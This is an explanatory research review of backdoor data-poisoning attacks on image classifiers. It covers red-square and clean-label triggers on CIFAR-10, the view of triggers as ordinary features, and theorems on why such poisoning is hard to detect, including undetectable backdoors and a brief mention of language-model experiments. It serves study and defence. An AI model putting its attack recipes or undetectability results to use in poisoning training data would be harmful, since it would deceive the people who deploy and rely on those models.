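# Backdoor or feature? How image classifiers learn from poisoned training examples

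## What a backdoor is and what a feature is

In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a machine-learning model by altering a small part of its training data. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but gives an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack. One of its models classified US street signs correctly, but mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a special sticker on it. Much of the later research treats the altered images as anomalies in otherwise clean data. On a rival view, the model learns the trigger just as it learns whiskers or wings, as one more property of images that helps to predict the label.

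### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. Many experiments on backdoors use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and frog. It has 5,000 training images per class and 10,000 test images in total. ImageNet, the other standard collection, has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

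Training is a search for parameters $\theta$ that make the average error on the training images small:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and $L$ is a loss that grows as the model's score for the label falls. In practice, a computer takes a random batch of images, calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the loss on that batch, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. Images that the model currently gets wrong have the most influence on these steps, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. The formula has no term for where an image came from or whether a person would find its label sensible.

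### The red square

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple attack. The attacker picks 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images at random (500 of 50,000), paints a small red square on each, and changes all their labels to class 0 (airplane). About 50 of the 500 were already airplanes. The rest, such as frogs, trucks and cats, now have the wrong label.

A model that classifies these 500 images by their contents will get most of them wrong, and the loss will stay high. Training lowers the loss by making the model respond to the square instead, which gets all 500 right. The attacker can then paste the same square onto a photograph of a horse, and the model will classify it as "airplane".

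Khaddaj and colleagues put the general case as follows. The attacker sees a clean training set $S$ and has a budget $\alpha$, the largest fraction of it that he may alter (0.01 in the example). He splits $S$ into a part to poison, $S_P$, with $|S_P| \le \alpha|S|$, and a remainder $S_C$. He also chooses a trigger function $\tau$, which takes an image with its label and returns an altered pair: here, the image with a square on it and the label "airplane". The poisoned examples are $P = \tau(S_P)$, and the victim trains on $S_C \cup P$. Write $\mathrm{Perf}(A \to B)$ for the average performance on dataset $B$ of a model trained on dataset $A$. For a set $S'$ of images that interest him, the attacker has two aims:

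- **Effectiveness:** $\mathrm{Perf}(S_C \cup P \to \tau(S'))$ is large. Since $\tau$ changes labels too, "airplane" counts as the right answer for a horse with a square.
- **Imperceptibility:** $\mathrm{Perf}(S_C \cup P \to S') \approx \mathrm{Perf}(S \to S')$. On clean images the poisoned model does about as well as an honest one.

"Imperceptibility" is a slightly misleading word, because it refers to the model's behaviour, and the square itself may be clearly visible. Both aims come from Gu and colleagues. Their attacker trains a model for a customer, who tests it on his own images and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. The attacker considered here can change only the data, while theirs could do anything during training, even set the parameters by hand.

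### Wrong labels and right ones

The red-square attack is a dirty-label attack, which means it gives poisoned images a label that does not fit them. Such attacks need few poisoned images. When Turner and colleagues reproduced the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough. But anyone who looks at a poisoned image, such as a frog labelled "airplane", will see that the label is wrong.

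A clean-label attack leaves the correct label in place. In the simplest version, the attacker paints the square only on real airplanes. Turner and colleagues found that this mostly fails. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten possible target classes. They argue that the model can already recognise these images by their ordinary contents, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger.

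Their remedy was to make the poisoned images hard to recognise. Before adding the trigger, they changed each image $x$ slightly, in the direction that most confuses a separately trained classifier:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x', y, \theta)$$

A person would still say that the picture matches its label. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time on half of the classes. Turner and colleagues also tracked the loss during training. It was low on the poisoned images but stayed high throughout on the same images with the trigger removed, so the model used the trigger to classify those images correctly.

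Other groups have had more success with the simple version. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, put a small sticker on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all from the target class, and reached 64.1%. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, report 100% at a poison rate of 0.5%. "Mostly fails" is therefore too strong as a general rule, and the outcome probably depends on the network, the trigger and the target class.

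These percentages are attack success rates: the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues leave out test images that belong to the target class already. The survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, defines the rate over all test images, and on that definition even an unpoisoned ten-class model scores about 10%. A second measure is accuracy on triggered images, the share for which the model still gives the true class. Khaddaj and colleagues measured both, along with accuracy on clean images, for several attacks on CIFAR-10 (rounded to whole percentages):

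| Attack | Poison ratio | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, triggered images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 87% | 20% | 88% |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 87% | 13% | 96% |
| Clean-label, images made harder | 1.5% | 87% | 76% | 16% |
| Clean-label, images made harder | 5% | 87% | 42% | 59% |
| Clean-label, simple | 5% | 87% | 72% | 26% |
| Clean-label, simple | 10% | 87% | 52% | 51% |

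The clean-image column barely changes, so testing a model on clean images will not expose a backdoor. The last two columns need not add up to 100%. At 96% success, the model is still right on 13% of triggered images, mainly because one test image in ten shows the target class, which makes the attacker's answer correct. In the weaker attacks, the model also assigns some triggered images to a class that is neither the true one nor the attacker's target.

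### Features

In everyday speech a feature of an image is something like "has cat ears". Khaddaj and colleagues make this exact: a feature is a function $\phi$ that takes an image and returns 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. The support of a feature is the set of training examples in which it is present:

$$\Phi(S) = \{(x,y) \in S : \phi(x) = 1\}$$

The red square fits the definition of a feature. Let $\phi_p$ return 1 for images with the square and 0 for all others. Its support is the 500 poisoned examples, plus any photograph that originally contained such a square. Gu and colleagues had already described the trigger as a function from inputs to 0 or 1.

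The definition is very broad, because for any collection of images, however arbitrary, there is a function that picks it out. Khaddaj and colleagues concede that in reality one would want to restrict $\phi$ to a class of valid features. The definition also doesn't refer to labels, so a feature need not help to predict anything.

For that one needs a second definition, from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Their features are real-valued scores $f(x)$, such as how furry an image looks, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it agrees with the label on average:

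$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still agrees after an adversary has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

The set $\Delta(x)$ contains the permitted changes. A common choice lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. A useful feature that fails the second test for every $\gamma \ge 0$ is called a useful non-robust feature.

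Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of airplanes (+1) and cats (−1), and a score is +1 when the image contains a wing-like outline and −1 when it does not. If the score matches the label in 80% of the images of each class, its usefulness is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. If the permitted changes can make the score wrong in a further 10% of images, $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ remains, and the outline is a robust feature. A faint texture that matches the label 90% of the time is more useful, at $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. But if a tiny change can reverse it in every image, its worst-case average is $-1$, and it is a non-robust feature. Ordinary training would still favour the texture because it only minimises the loss, which, as Ilyas and colleagues stress, does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features.

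The same calculation applies to the red square. Suppose 1% of the images contain it, all labelled +1, and the labels among the rest are balanced. After rescaling, the square's score is about 9.95 where it is present and −0.1 where it is absent, so its usefulness is $0.01 \times 9.95 \approx 0.1$. This is much lower than 0.8, even though the square predicts the label correctly every time it appears, because usefulness is averaged over the whole dataset and the square is rare. Feature strength is a better measure for rare features. It is the change in the model's output on images with a feature when one more such example is added to the training set.

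### A backdoor can be a robust feature

A planted pattern can be a robust feature, and the red square is an example. A permitted change of 8 turns pure red (255, 0, 0) into at worst (247, 8, 8), which is still red, and no change of that size can paint a square onto a photograph of a cat that has none. The square therefore keeps almost all of its usefulness of 0.1, which makes it a robust feature by the definition. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) made the same observation about single-pixel triggers in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, noting that a model could ignore one only if it were protected against very large changes.

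Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training can make backdoors more successful. This method trains a model on the worst permitted version of each image, so that it stops relying on brittle features. It raised the success of their clean-label sticker from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. They reason that a model pushed towards robust features will rely on the sticker, which is itself a robust feature. They also tried a trigger that removes the blue from a small region, which they regard as non-robust, and its success on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5% to 72.4%. Their reasoning could also explain this rise, because deleting a colour channel can change pixel values by far more than 8, so the trigger may well be robust by the formal definition even though people hardly notice it.

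Experiments by Gao and colleagues show that some backdoors are robust and others are not, depending on which changes to the image are permitted. Against a 3-by-3 checkerboard patch, adversarial training with colour changes of up to 12 left the attack success rate at 100%. At 16, the rate fell close to zero, but accuracy on clean images was down to about 70%. When the training permitted slight warping of the image instead, the success rate dropped to about zero while clean accuracy stayed near 85%. For another attack, which blended a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image, colour changes of just 4 cut the success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%.

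Genuine features can also be robust or non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues found that useful non-robust features are widespread in standard image datasets, where nobody planted them. A pattern is called a backdoor because of where it came from and what someone does with it. Robustness is a separate property, which describes how well the pattern still predicts the label when the image changes a little.

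### Two explanations

The older explanation for why the model responds to the square is that the poisoned examples are outliers. Tran and colleagues make this clearer by treating the images that share a label as two populations, a large clean one and a small corrupted one. The task is then to separate them with robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with partly corrupted data. In the red-square example, the label "airplane" covers about 4,950 untouched airplanes and 500 images with squares, most of which show something other than an airplane.

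There is good evidence that dirty-label poison stands out. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it over a training set with 100 poisoned images among 50,000. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, while a random draw of 300 would be expected to contain fewer than one. These images stand out because their labels are wrong, and a clean-label attack uses no wrong labels. Tran and colleagues could not separate poisoned images from clean ones by their raw pixels, only by their internal representation in a network that had already trained on the poisoned data.

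Khaddaj and colleagues propose the other account, in which the trigger is one more feature and the poisoned examples are its support. The model learns the square because the square predicts the label, and it would learn any natural property that predicted the label as reliably. A mathematical result in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) is consistent with this account. In a simplified model of a classifier, the clean network has no unit that responds to the trigger. Poisoning produces one, with a weight proportional to the fraction of poisoned data and, for a hidden trigger, to the square of the trigger's size. The unit arises from ordinary fitting to the training data, much as it would for a feature that nobody had planted.

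Both accounts can be true of a particular attack. A mislabelled frog image with a red square is an odd training example, and it also supports a feature. The accounts differ on whether the oddness matters. If poisoned examples are inherently outliers, a good enough statistical test should find them without information about the attack, and clean data should contain nothing that behaves like a trigger. If they are only support for a feature, some unpoisoned images should also create backdoors in a model, and a detector will need an assumption about triggers or natural images to tell the two apart.

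## What theory says about telling triggers from features

Khaddaj and colleagues claim that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor trigger from a feature that was already in the dataset without assuming something about natural images or the attack. They support this with an argument and examples, including a hat that works as a trigger on ImageNet, but they do not prove a general impossibility theorem. An invented case makes the argument exact, and other researchers have proved related theorems.

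### Two histories of one dataset

Suppose a training set of 50,000 images includes 5,000 cats, 500 of them wearing hats. An attacker may have added the hats so that he could later make the model call other animals cats, or the photographers may simply have liked cats in hats. The pixels and labels would be exactly the same in either case.

Let a detector be any procedure that takes a dataset $S$ and returns a list $A(S)$ of suspicious images. It may use random numbers, but it receives nothing else. If $H$ is the set of 500 hat pictures, the detector flags on average this share of them:

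$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|A(S) \cap H|}{500}$$

This number is the detection rate if an attacker added the hats, and the false-alarm rate if the photographers did. Since $S$ is the same either way, the two rates are equal. A detector that flags 96% of these pictures when they are poisoned would also flag 96% of them when they are not.

Examining a trained model instead of the data would not help tell the two histories apart, because training also uses only $S$ and random numbers. The hat would work equally well as a trigger in both. A defender could still discover that the model relies on hats and might remove the pictures for that reason, whoever took them. Khaddaj and colleagues propose something similar when they assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset.

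In practice, an attacker who pastes hats onto photographs may leave traces such as hard edges. Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that more careful editing or an image generator could hide them. The attacker could also contribute real, unedited photographs of cats in hats.

The red-square attack looks like a harder case for the claim. Photographers do not normally produce 500 pictures of assorted objects that all have the same red square and the label "airplane". Bayes' rule shows how this counts as evidence:

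$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid S)}{P(\text{no attack}\mid S)} = \frac{P(S\mid \text{attack})}{P(S\mid \text{no attack})} \times \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})}$$

If the two hat histories were equally likely to produce the dataset, the first factor on the right is 1, and the data leave the odds unchanged. For the red squares, that factor is presumably enormous. But we can only say so by estimating how often ordinary photography and labelling would produce such a dataset, and that estimate is an assumption about natural data. The claim is therefore true of a detector that assumes nothing, but this does not mean that sensible assumptions are hard to find.

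### Why classical statistics does better

Robust statistics does offer guarantees against corrupted data. In the classical setting, a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data comes from a distribution of a known kind, and the adversary chooses the rest. A common assumption is that the clean data are sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve, or rarer:

$$P(|X-\mu| \ge t) \le 2e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$$

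Suppose that 49,500 measurements come from such a distribution with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and that an adversary sets another 500 to the value 10. By the formula, we should expect fewer than one clean measurement beyond 5 in either direction, so a statistician who finds 500 knows that something is wrong. The adversary could hide the 500 values by setting them all to 2, but that would move the average of the whole dataset by only about 0.02. So the corruption is either easy to find or has little effect on the estimate.

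Neither half of this reasoning applies to backdoors in images. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that we have almost no formal description of how image datasets are distributed. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, and no known formula gives the probability that a photograph will contain a particular combination of them. Rarity is also a poor sign of corruption, because many features that a classifier needs, such as a rare breed of dog, occur in only a few training images. A detector that removed every small, unusual group of images would also remove the images of that breed.

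The damage also differs, because someone who wants to corrupt an average has to move it, while a backdoor attacker only wants to control the images that contain his trigger. A successful attack can also escape some detectors that look for a statistical trace called a spectral signature. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) analyses kernel models, which make predictions by using a function called a kernel to measure how similar an input is to the training examples. Non-linear kernels, unlike linear ones, have a "twilight zone" in which poisoning works but leaves no spectral signature.

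### A no-free-lunch theorem

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved an impossibility result in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. In their set-up, clean examples follow a distribution $P_0$. An attacker replaces a fraction $\gamma$ of them with examples from another distribution $P_b$, so the poisoned training data follow the mixture $P_1 = \gamma P_b + (1-\gamma)P_0$. The detector must decide whether $N$ examples came from $P_0$ or $P_1$. Its error is the chance of a wrong answer when the two distributions are equally likely, so a coin toss has an error of 1/2.

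A detector that knew $P_0$ would know how often photographers put hats on cats, and it could often tell the two hat histories apart. The theorem shows that even this knowledge is not always enough. Pichler and colleagues measure the difference between $P_0$ and $P_b$ by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. They require it to be at least $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ may be small but not zero. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is a clean distribution and an attack against which it does no better than a coin toss. If the number of possible examples is finite but very large, say $|\mathcal{X}|$, a guaranteed error of at most $\alpha$ requires at least roughly

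$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

training examples. There are $256^{3072}$, or about $10^{7398}$, possible CIFAR-10 images. With $\beta = 0.01$ and an allowed error of 10%, the detector would need about $10^{3698}$ of them, and the actual training set has 50,000.

A simple example helps explain the result. Suppose clean images are drawn uniformly from an enormous collection, and the attacker draws his from a secret hundredth of it. The total variation is then 0.99, close to its maximum of 1, yet every image he supplies also belongs to the clean collection. Only repeated images could reveal him, since they are more common in a smaller pool, but with a collection this large a detector would wait practically forever for a repeat. If the attacker's images never occur in clean data ($\beta = 0$), a detector that knows $P_0$ can recognise them.

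The theorem is limited because it does not require the attack to work. A secret set containing a hundredth of all images need not share a pattern, and a network could hardly learn to recognise the set from a few hundred examples. So some of the undetectable attacks that the theorem covers would not install a usable backdoor. Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can succeed in particular settings. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that no earlier poisoning attack came with a formal guarantee that no efficient test could detect it.

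In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attacks in which the model learns the rule for recognising a trigger only from the labels of the training examples. He proves that if the attacker can install the rule with $m$ labelled examples, a defender who has $m$ such examples can repeat the training and use the resulting model to recognise triggers. Such an attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. Kaneko's experiments on language models agree with this: when a secret key made the rule hard to learn, both the attack and the attempt to reconstruct the rule did no better than chance. But his defender starts with examples that someone has correctly marked as triggered or not triggered, and Kaneko says that detecting a backdoor is a separate problem. In the hat case, the defender can easily find the rule "wears a hat" but does not know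 whether anyone meant harm by it.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that a malicious trainer can choose the random numbers in the first layer of certain networks so that the backdoored model is statistically almost identical to one trained honestly. The trainer leaves the training data unchanged, so the theorem does not show whether a defender can tell poisoned data from clean data.

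### When a classifier has room for a backdoor

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies when a classifier can learn a trigger without getting worse on clean data. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) restates the theory and tightens one of its bounds.

The setting has two classes, +1 and −1, and a true labelling rule $h^*$. The learner has a fixed family of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$ that contains $h^*$, and picks one with the fewest errors on the training data. The attacker knows $h^*$ and the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of clean inputs, and chooses a target class $t$ and a trigger that does not change the true class of clean inputs. In this dirty-label attack, the attacker takes clean examples of the other class, adds the trigger, and labels them $t$. The attack succeeds if some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ fits the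 clean and poisoned examples without error, and the learner's classifier assigns nearly all triggered inputs of the other class to $t$.

Whether this can happen depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorisation capacity. It is the largest number $k$ of separate, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ that the learner could label in any way it liked and still be right on clean data. Formally, for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$ there must be a classifier $\hat{h}$ in $\mathcal{H}$ such that

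$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)] = 1$$

Only sets that the attacker can reach with one of his triggers count toward the capacity. An attack can meet the conditions for success if and only if the capacity is at least 1. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can install $k$ different triggers at once.

A linear classifier in two dimensions shows how an attack succeeds. Suppose all clean points $(x_1, x_2)$ lie on the horizontal axis, with $x_1$ between −5 and 5, and the true class is the sign of $x_1$. The trigger adds 1 to $x_2$, and the target class is −1. Consider the classifier

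$$\hat{h}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x_1 - 10x_2)$$

On clean points $x_2$ is 0, so this classifier is always right. On triggered points it takes the sign of $x_1 - 10$, which is at most −5, so it always outputs −1. The attacker has put the rule in the second dimension, which is of no use for the original task.

The same holds in higher dimensions. If the clean data occupy only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d - s$. The attacker may not need to know which dimensions are free. Manoj shows that a random direction works as a trigger with probability at least $1-\delta$ if every clean point lies at least a distance $\gamma$ from the boundary between the classes and $d$ is at least of the order of $(s + \log(1/\delta))/\gamma^2$. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs also doesn't grow with the clean dataset, so they can be a tiny share of the data.

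Now suppose the clean points fill a square around the origin and triggered points stay inside it. The classifier above would misclassify many clean points, as would any other straight line through the origin except the true boundary. So the capacity is zero, and no attack can succeed. Manoj proves this for convex regions in any number of dimensions, if clean data reach every part of the region.

Filling the space does not protect more flexible classifiers, though. Suppose the true rule on the interval from 0 to 1 switches class $s$ times, and the learner may use up to $d$ switches. A classifier can give a wrong answer at a single point by adding two switches, so the capacity is at least $\lfloor (d-s)/2 \rfloor$. Manoj and Blum do not calculate the capacity of an image network, but the success of the red-square attack suggests that it is above zero.

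These theorems explain why a model can learn a trigger, but they don't show that the trigger is hard to find. In the example with the horizontal axis, a defender who knew where clean points lie would spot every poisoned one immediately. The framework requires that triggered inputs appear in clean data with probability zero, since otherwise the backdoored classifier would make mistakes on clean data. A real attacker doesn't need such a strict condition. If 0.1% of clean images happened to contain the trigger, the backdoor would lower clean accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which few people would notice. The cats in hats fall outside the framework because their labels are correct.

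### Filtering and robust learning

Manoj and Blum also studied what a defender can do if he knows the set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible triggers. He can then train a classifier to ignore all of them, by minimising the robust loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{h}, S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\Big[\sup_{\text{patch} \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{h}(\text{patch}(x)) \ne y\}\Big]$$

The robust loss is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong when each carries the worst possible trigger. Minimizing it is a form of adversarial training, and it can also expose an attack. A classifier that ignores red squares will call a frog a frog with or without one, so it cannot fit a training example that shows a frog with a red square and the label "airplane". If there are many such examples, the robust loss stays high, and the defender rejects the dataset. If the loss is low, the defender has a classifier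 that resists the triggers. Manoj and Blum tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the robust loss on the training data rose with the share of poisoned examples.

Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training strengthened a sticker trigger. Their finding is compatible with the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the trigger is in $\mathcal{F}$ and their training covered only small changes of colour.

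The defender might instead try to delete the poisoned examples before training. Manoj and Blum call this backdoor filtering, and they call learning a classifier with low robust loss on new data robust generalisation. They proved that the two problems are nearly equivalent:

- A good filter gives a robust classifier if at most a third of the training data is poisoned. The filter has to keep nearly all the clean examples and leave a dataset on which some classifier has low robust loss. The defender then minimises the robust loss on what is left.
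- A robust learning method gives a filter if at most a sixth of the data is poisoned. The defender splits the data at random into two halves and trains a robust classifier on each. He runs each classifier on the half that it has not seen, and deletes the examples it gets wrong.

The second construction needs a learning method that tolerates twice the overall share of poison, partly because one half may by chance receive more poison than the other. Manoj attributes this factor of two to the present analysis. Both results also require enough clean examples, a target error of at most 10%, and a robust loss with finite VC dimension (a measure of how flexibly a family of functions can label data). They show what is possible with enough data, but to turn one solution into the other in reasonable time, the defender must also be able to minimise the robust loss efficiently, which may be infeasible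 for some classifiers.

Even with the equivalence, the defender needs assumptions to build a filter that works. The defender has to know in advance which changes could be triggers, and that these changes do not alter an image's true class. The dataset does not provide this knowledge, such as the fact that adding a red square to an image of a frog does not make it an image of an airplane.

### Does a wrong label give the attack away?

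One could object that dirty-label poison is unlike a natural feature, because anyone can see that the labels are wrong.

A person who sees that a frog with a red square is mislabeled "airplane" is using knowledge from outside the dataset, including what frogs and airplanes are and what the label "airplane" is supposed to cover. A vehicle classifier might have the classes "van", "car" and "emergency vehicle". Most vans in its training set are labeled "van", but a few have a small blue light on the roof and are labeled "emergency vehicle". Formally, this is the same as the red-square attack, because a small mark overrides everything else in the picture and changes the label. A detector that looks for exceptions could find both the vans with blue lights and the frogs with red squares, but it would need information about what the labels mean to keep the vans and remove the frogs.

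In Manoj and Blum's model, this knowledge is the true labelling rule $h^*$. A defender who had $h^*$ could check every training label against it and find all the poisoned examples, but would then have no need to train a classifier.

The objection does not refute Khaddaj and colleagues, whose claim is about detection without outside knowledge. It is sound practical advice, because people can recognise frogs and a defender has no reason to ignore that knowledge. But it only helps against wrong labels. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label attack, which leaves the labels correct. Its checkerboard pattern comes from a formula, so the attacker can design it without access to the data or a model of his own.

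### What can break the tie

A defender can use outside information about what the images show, where they came from, which examples to trust, and how an attacker is likely to behave.

Someone who knew what each image shows could identify every poisoned image in the red-square attack except the 50 or so real airplanes, which are probably too few to install the backdoor by themselves. Knowing what the images show wouldn't help with the cats in hats, because they really are cats.

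Provenance records can separate the two hat histories even though the pixels are identical. It would be suspicious if all 500 pictures came from one new account, and reassuring if they came from 400 established photographers. A sample of trusted photographs, which some detectors use, can also help. Hats appear on 10% of the cats in the training set. If photographers like cats in hats, about 10 of every 100 trusted cat pictures should show one, and the chance of finding none in 100 is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. This comparison works because someone thought to count hats, whereas a defender who compared the two collections on every conceivable property would find many differences that arose by chance.

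A defender who assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed patch can search for one and may well find the red square, but will miss the hats. Pichler and colleagues conclude from their theorem that every detection method has to make some such assumption about the attack, openly or not. They also observe that almost all studies of defences test only models that contain a backdoor and do not report how often the method flags a clean one.

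## Experiments in which models learn real features from altered or mislabelled images

If a trigger is an ordinary feature, a model should learn planted and natural patterns in the same way. It should also be able to learn something true about ordinary photographs from altered images. Researchers have tested this by training models on images that look mislabelled or contain changes too faint for people to notice. Most of these experiments alter every training image and use no trigger, so they are not backdoor attacks, but they show what a model learns from altered images.

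### Why training gives weight to whatever predicts the label

Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple classifier that multiplies each feature score $f(x)$ by a weight $w_f$, adds up the results, and predicts the sign of the total. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, the simplest loss (leaving out a constant term) is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y \cdot \sum_f w_f f(x)\Big]$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $w_f$ is $-\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)]$, the negative of the feature's usefulness. A training step from zero weights therefore gives each feature a weight proportional to its usefulness, no matter how the feature got into the images.

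In the earlier example with airplanes (+1) and cats (−1), the wing-like outline had a usefulness of 0.6, the faint texture 0.8, and the red square about 0.1. After one step of size 1, the weights equal these numbers. For a cat with a red square, the outline and the texture contribute −0.6 and −0.8. The square contributes about $0.1 \times 9.95 \approx 1.0$, because a rare feature has a large score where it is present. The total is −0.4, so the model still classifies the image as a cat.

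The losses used in practice, such as the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, change this result. Here $m$ is the label times the total score, so it is positive when the model is right. The influence of an example on the next step is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

An image of a cat with a square and the label "airplane" has $m = -0.4$ and an influence of 0.60. This is three times the influence of an unaltered airplane with the right outline and texture, which has $m \approx 1.4$ and an influence of 0.20. The poisoned images keep raising the weight of the square until the model classifies them as airplanes.

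*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calculates the final weights of a linear model when a genuine cue and a shortcut both agree with the label on every training example. Each weight is proportional to the size of its cue. If the genuine cue has size 1 and the shortcut has size 2, a test example whose shortcut points to the wrong label gets a score proportional to $1^2 - 2^2 = -3$, and the model misclassifies it. The larger cue determines the prediction, so the model would classify the example correctly if the genuine cue were larger.

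### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to classify normal photographs from features that people cannot see. Their experiment on CIFAR-10 had four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier $C$ on the normal training set.
2. For each training image $x$, they chose a target class $t$ and changed the image slightly so that $C$ would assign it to $t$:

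$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L_C(x', t)$$

3. They gave the changed image the label $t$.
4. They trained a new model on these images alone and tested it on the normal test set, with the true labels.

A typical pixel value changed by only about 2 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, so to a person the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

The researchers chose the target classes in two ways. In the random version, each image's target was drawn at random from the ten classes. In the fixed version, the target was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". For the fixed version, they also scored the model against shifted test labels, where "deer" counts as the right answer for a cat. As a control, they repeated the experiment with a classifier $C$ that had been trained adversarially and so made little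 use of non-robust features.

| Classifier used to alter the images | Target classes | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal training set) | – | 95.3% | – |
| Ordinary | Random | 63.3% | – |
| Ordinary | Fixed | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | Random | 25.2% | – |
| Adversarially trained | Fixed | 5.8% | 65.5% |

A model trained only on mislabelled images, such as cats labelled "deer" and dogs labelled "frog", still classified 43.7% of normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned this from the faint changes, since the visible contents would have led it to the wrong class every time. In the control, the changes contained little that an ordinary model could use, and the new model learned to match the visible contents to the shifted labels instead.

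The fixed version is the stricter test because small changes can also leak a little visible content into the images. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the new labels are random, the feature's average agreement with them starts at 0. An alteration that moves the feature by 0.1 towards the new label raises the agreement to 0.1, and a model could use that to classify real cats and dogs. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the same alteration only changes the agreement from −1 to −0.9, so a model that relied on this feature would get every normal photograph wrong.

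Goh (2019) confirmed this leakage in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% on normal test images after training on the random-label dataset, but only 6.81% after training on the fixed-label one. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which seems to be the figure for a different dataset, since the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. Leakage could therefore explain more of the random-label result than Goh's comparison suggests, and a stronger classifier might find still more of it, so the fixed-label result is more reliable.

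Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, and got 87.9% accuracy with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones. These numbers are harder to interpret because the "dog" class combines 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in the subset. Unless the researchers balanced the test set, a model that always predicted "dog" would be right more than half the time.

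### Alterations with nothing to learn from

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found small image changes that fool a classifier but contain no useful feature. He searched for changes that make one network predict the target class while ten other networks, trained on the same data, still predict the true class. These changes fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for changes made in the standard way.

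Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with both kinds of change. A model trained on images with the new kind of change scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones. It had learned the shifted labels, such as "deer" for cats, and had learned nothing from the alterations.

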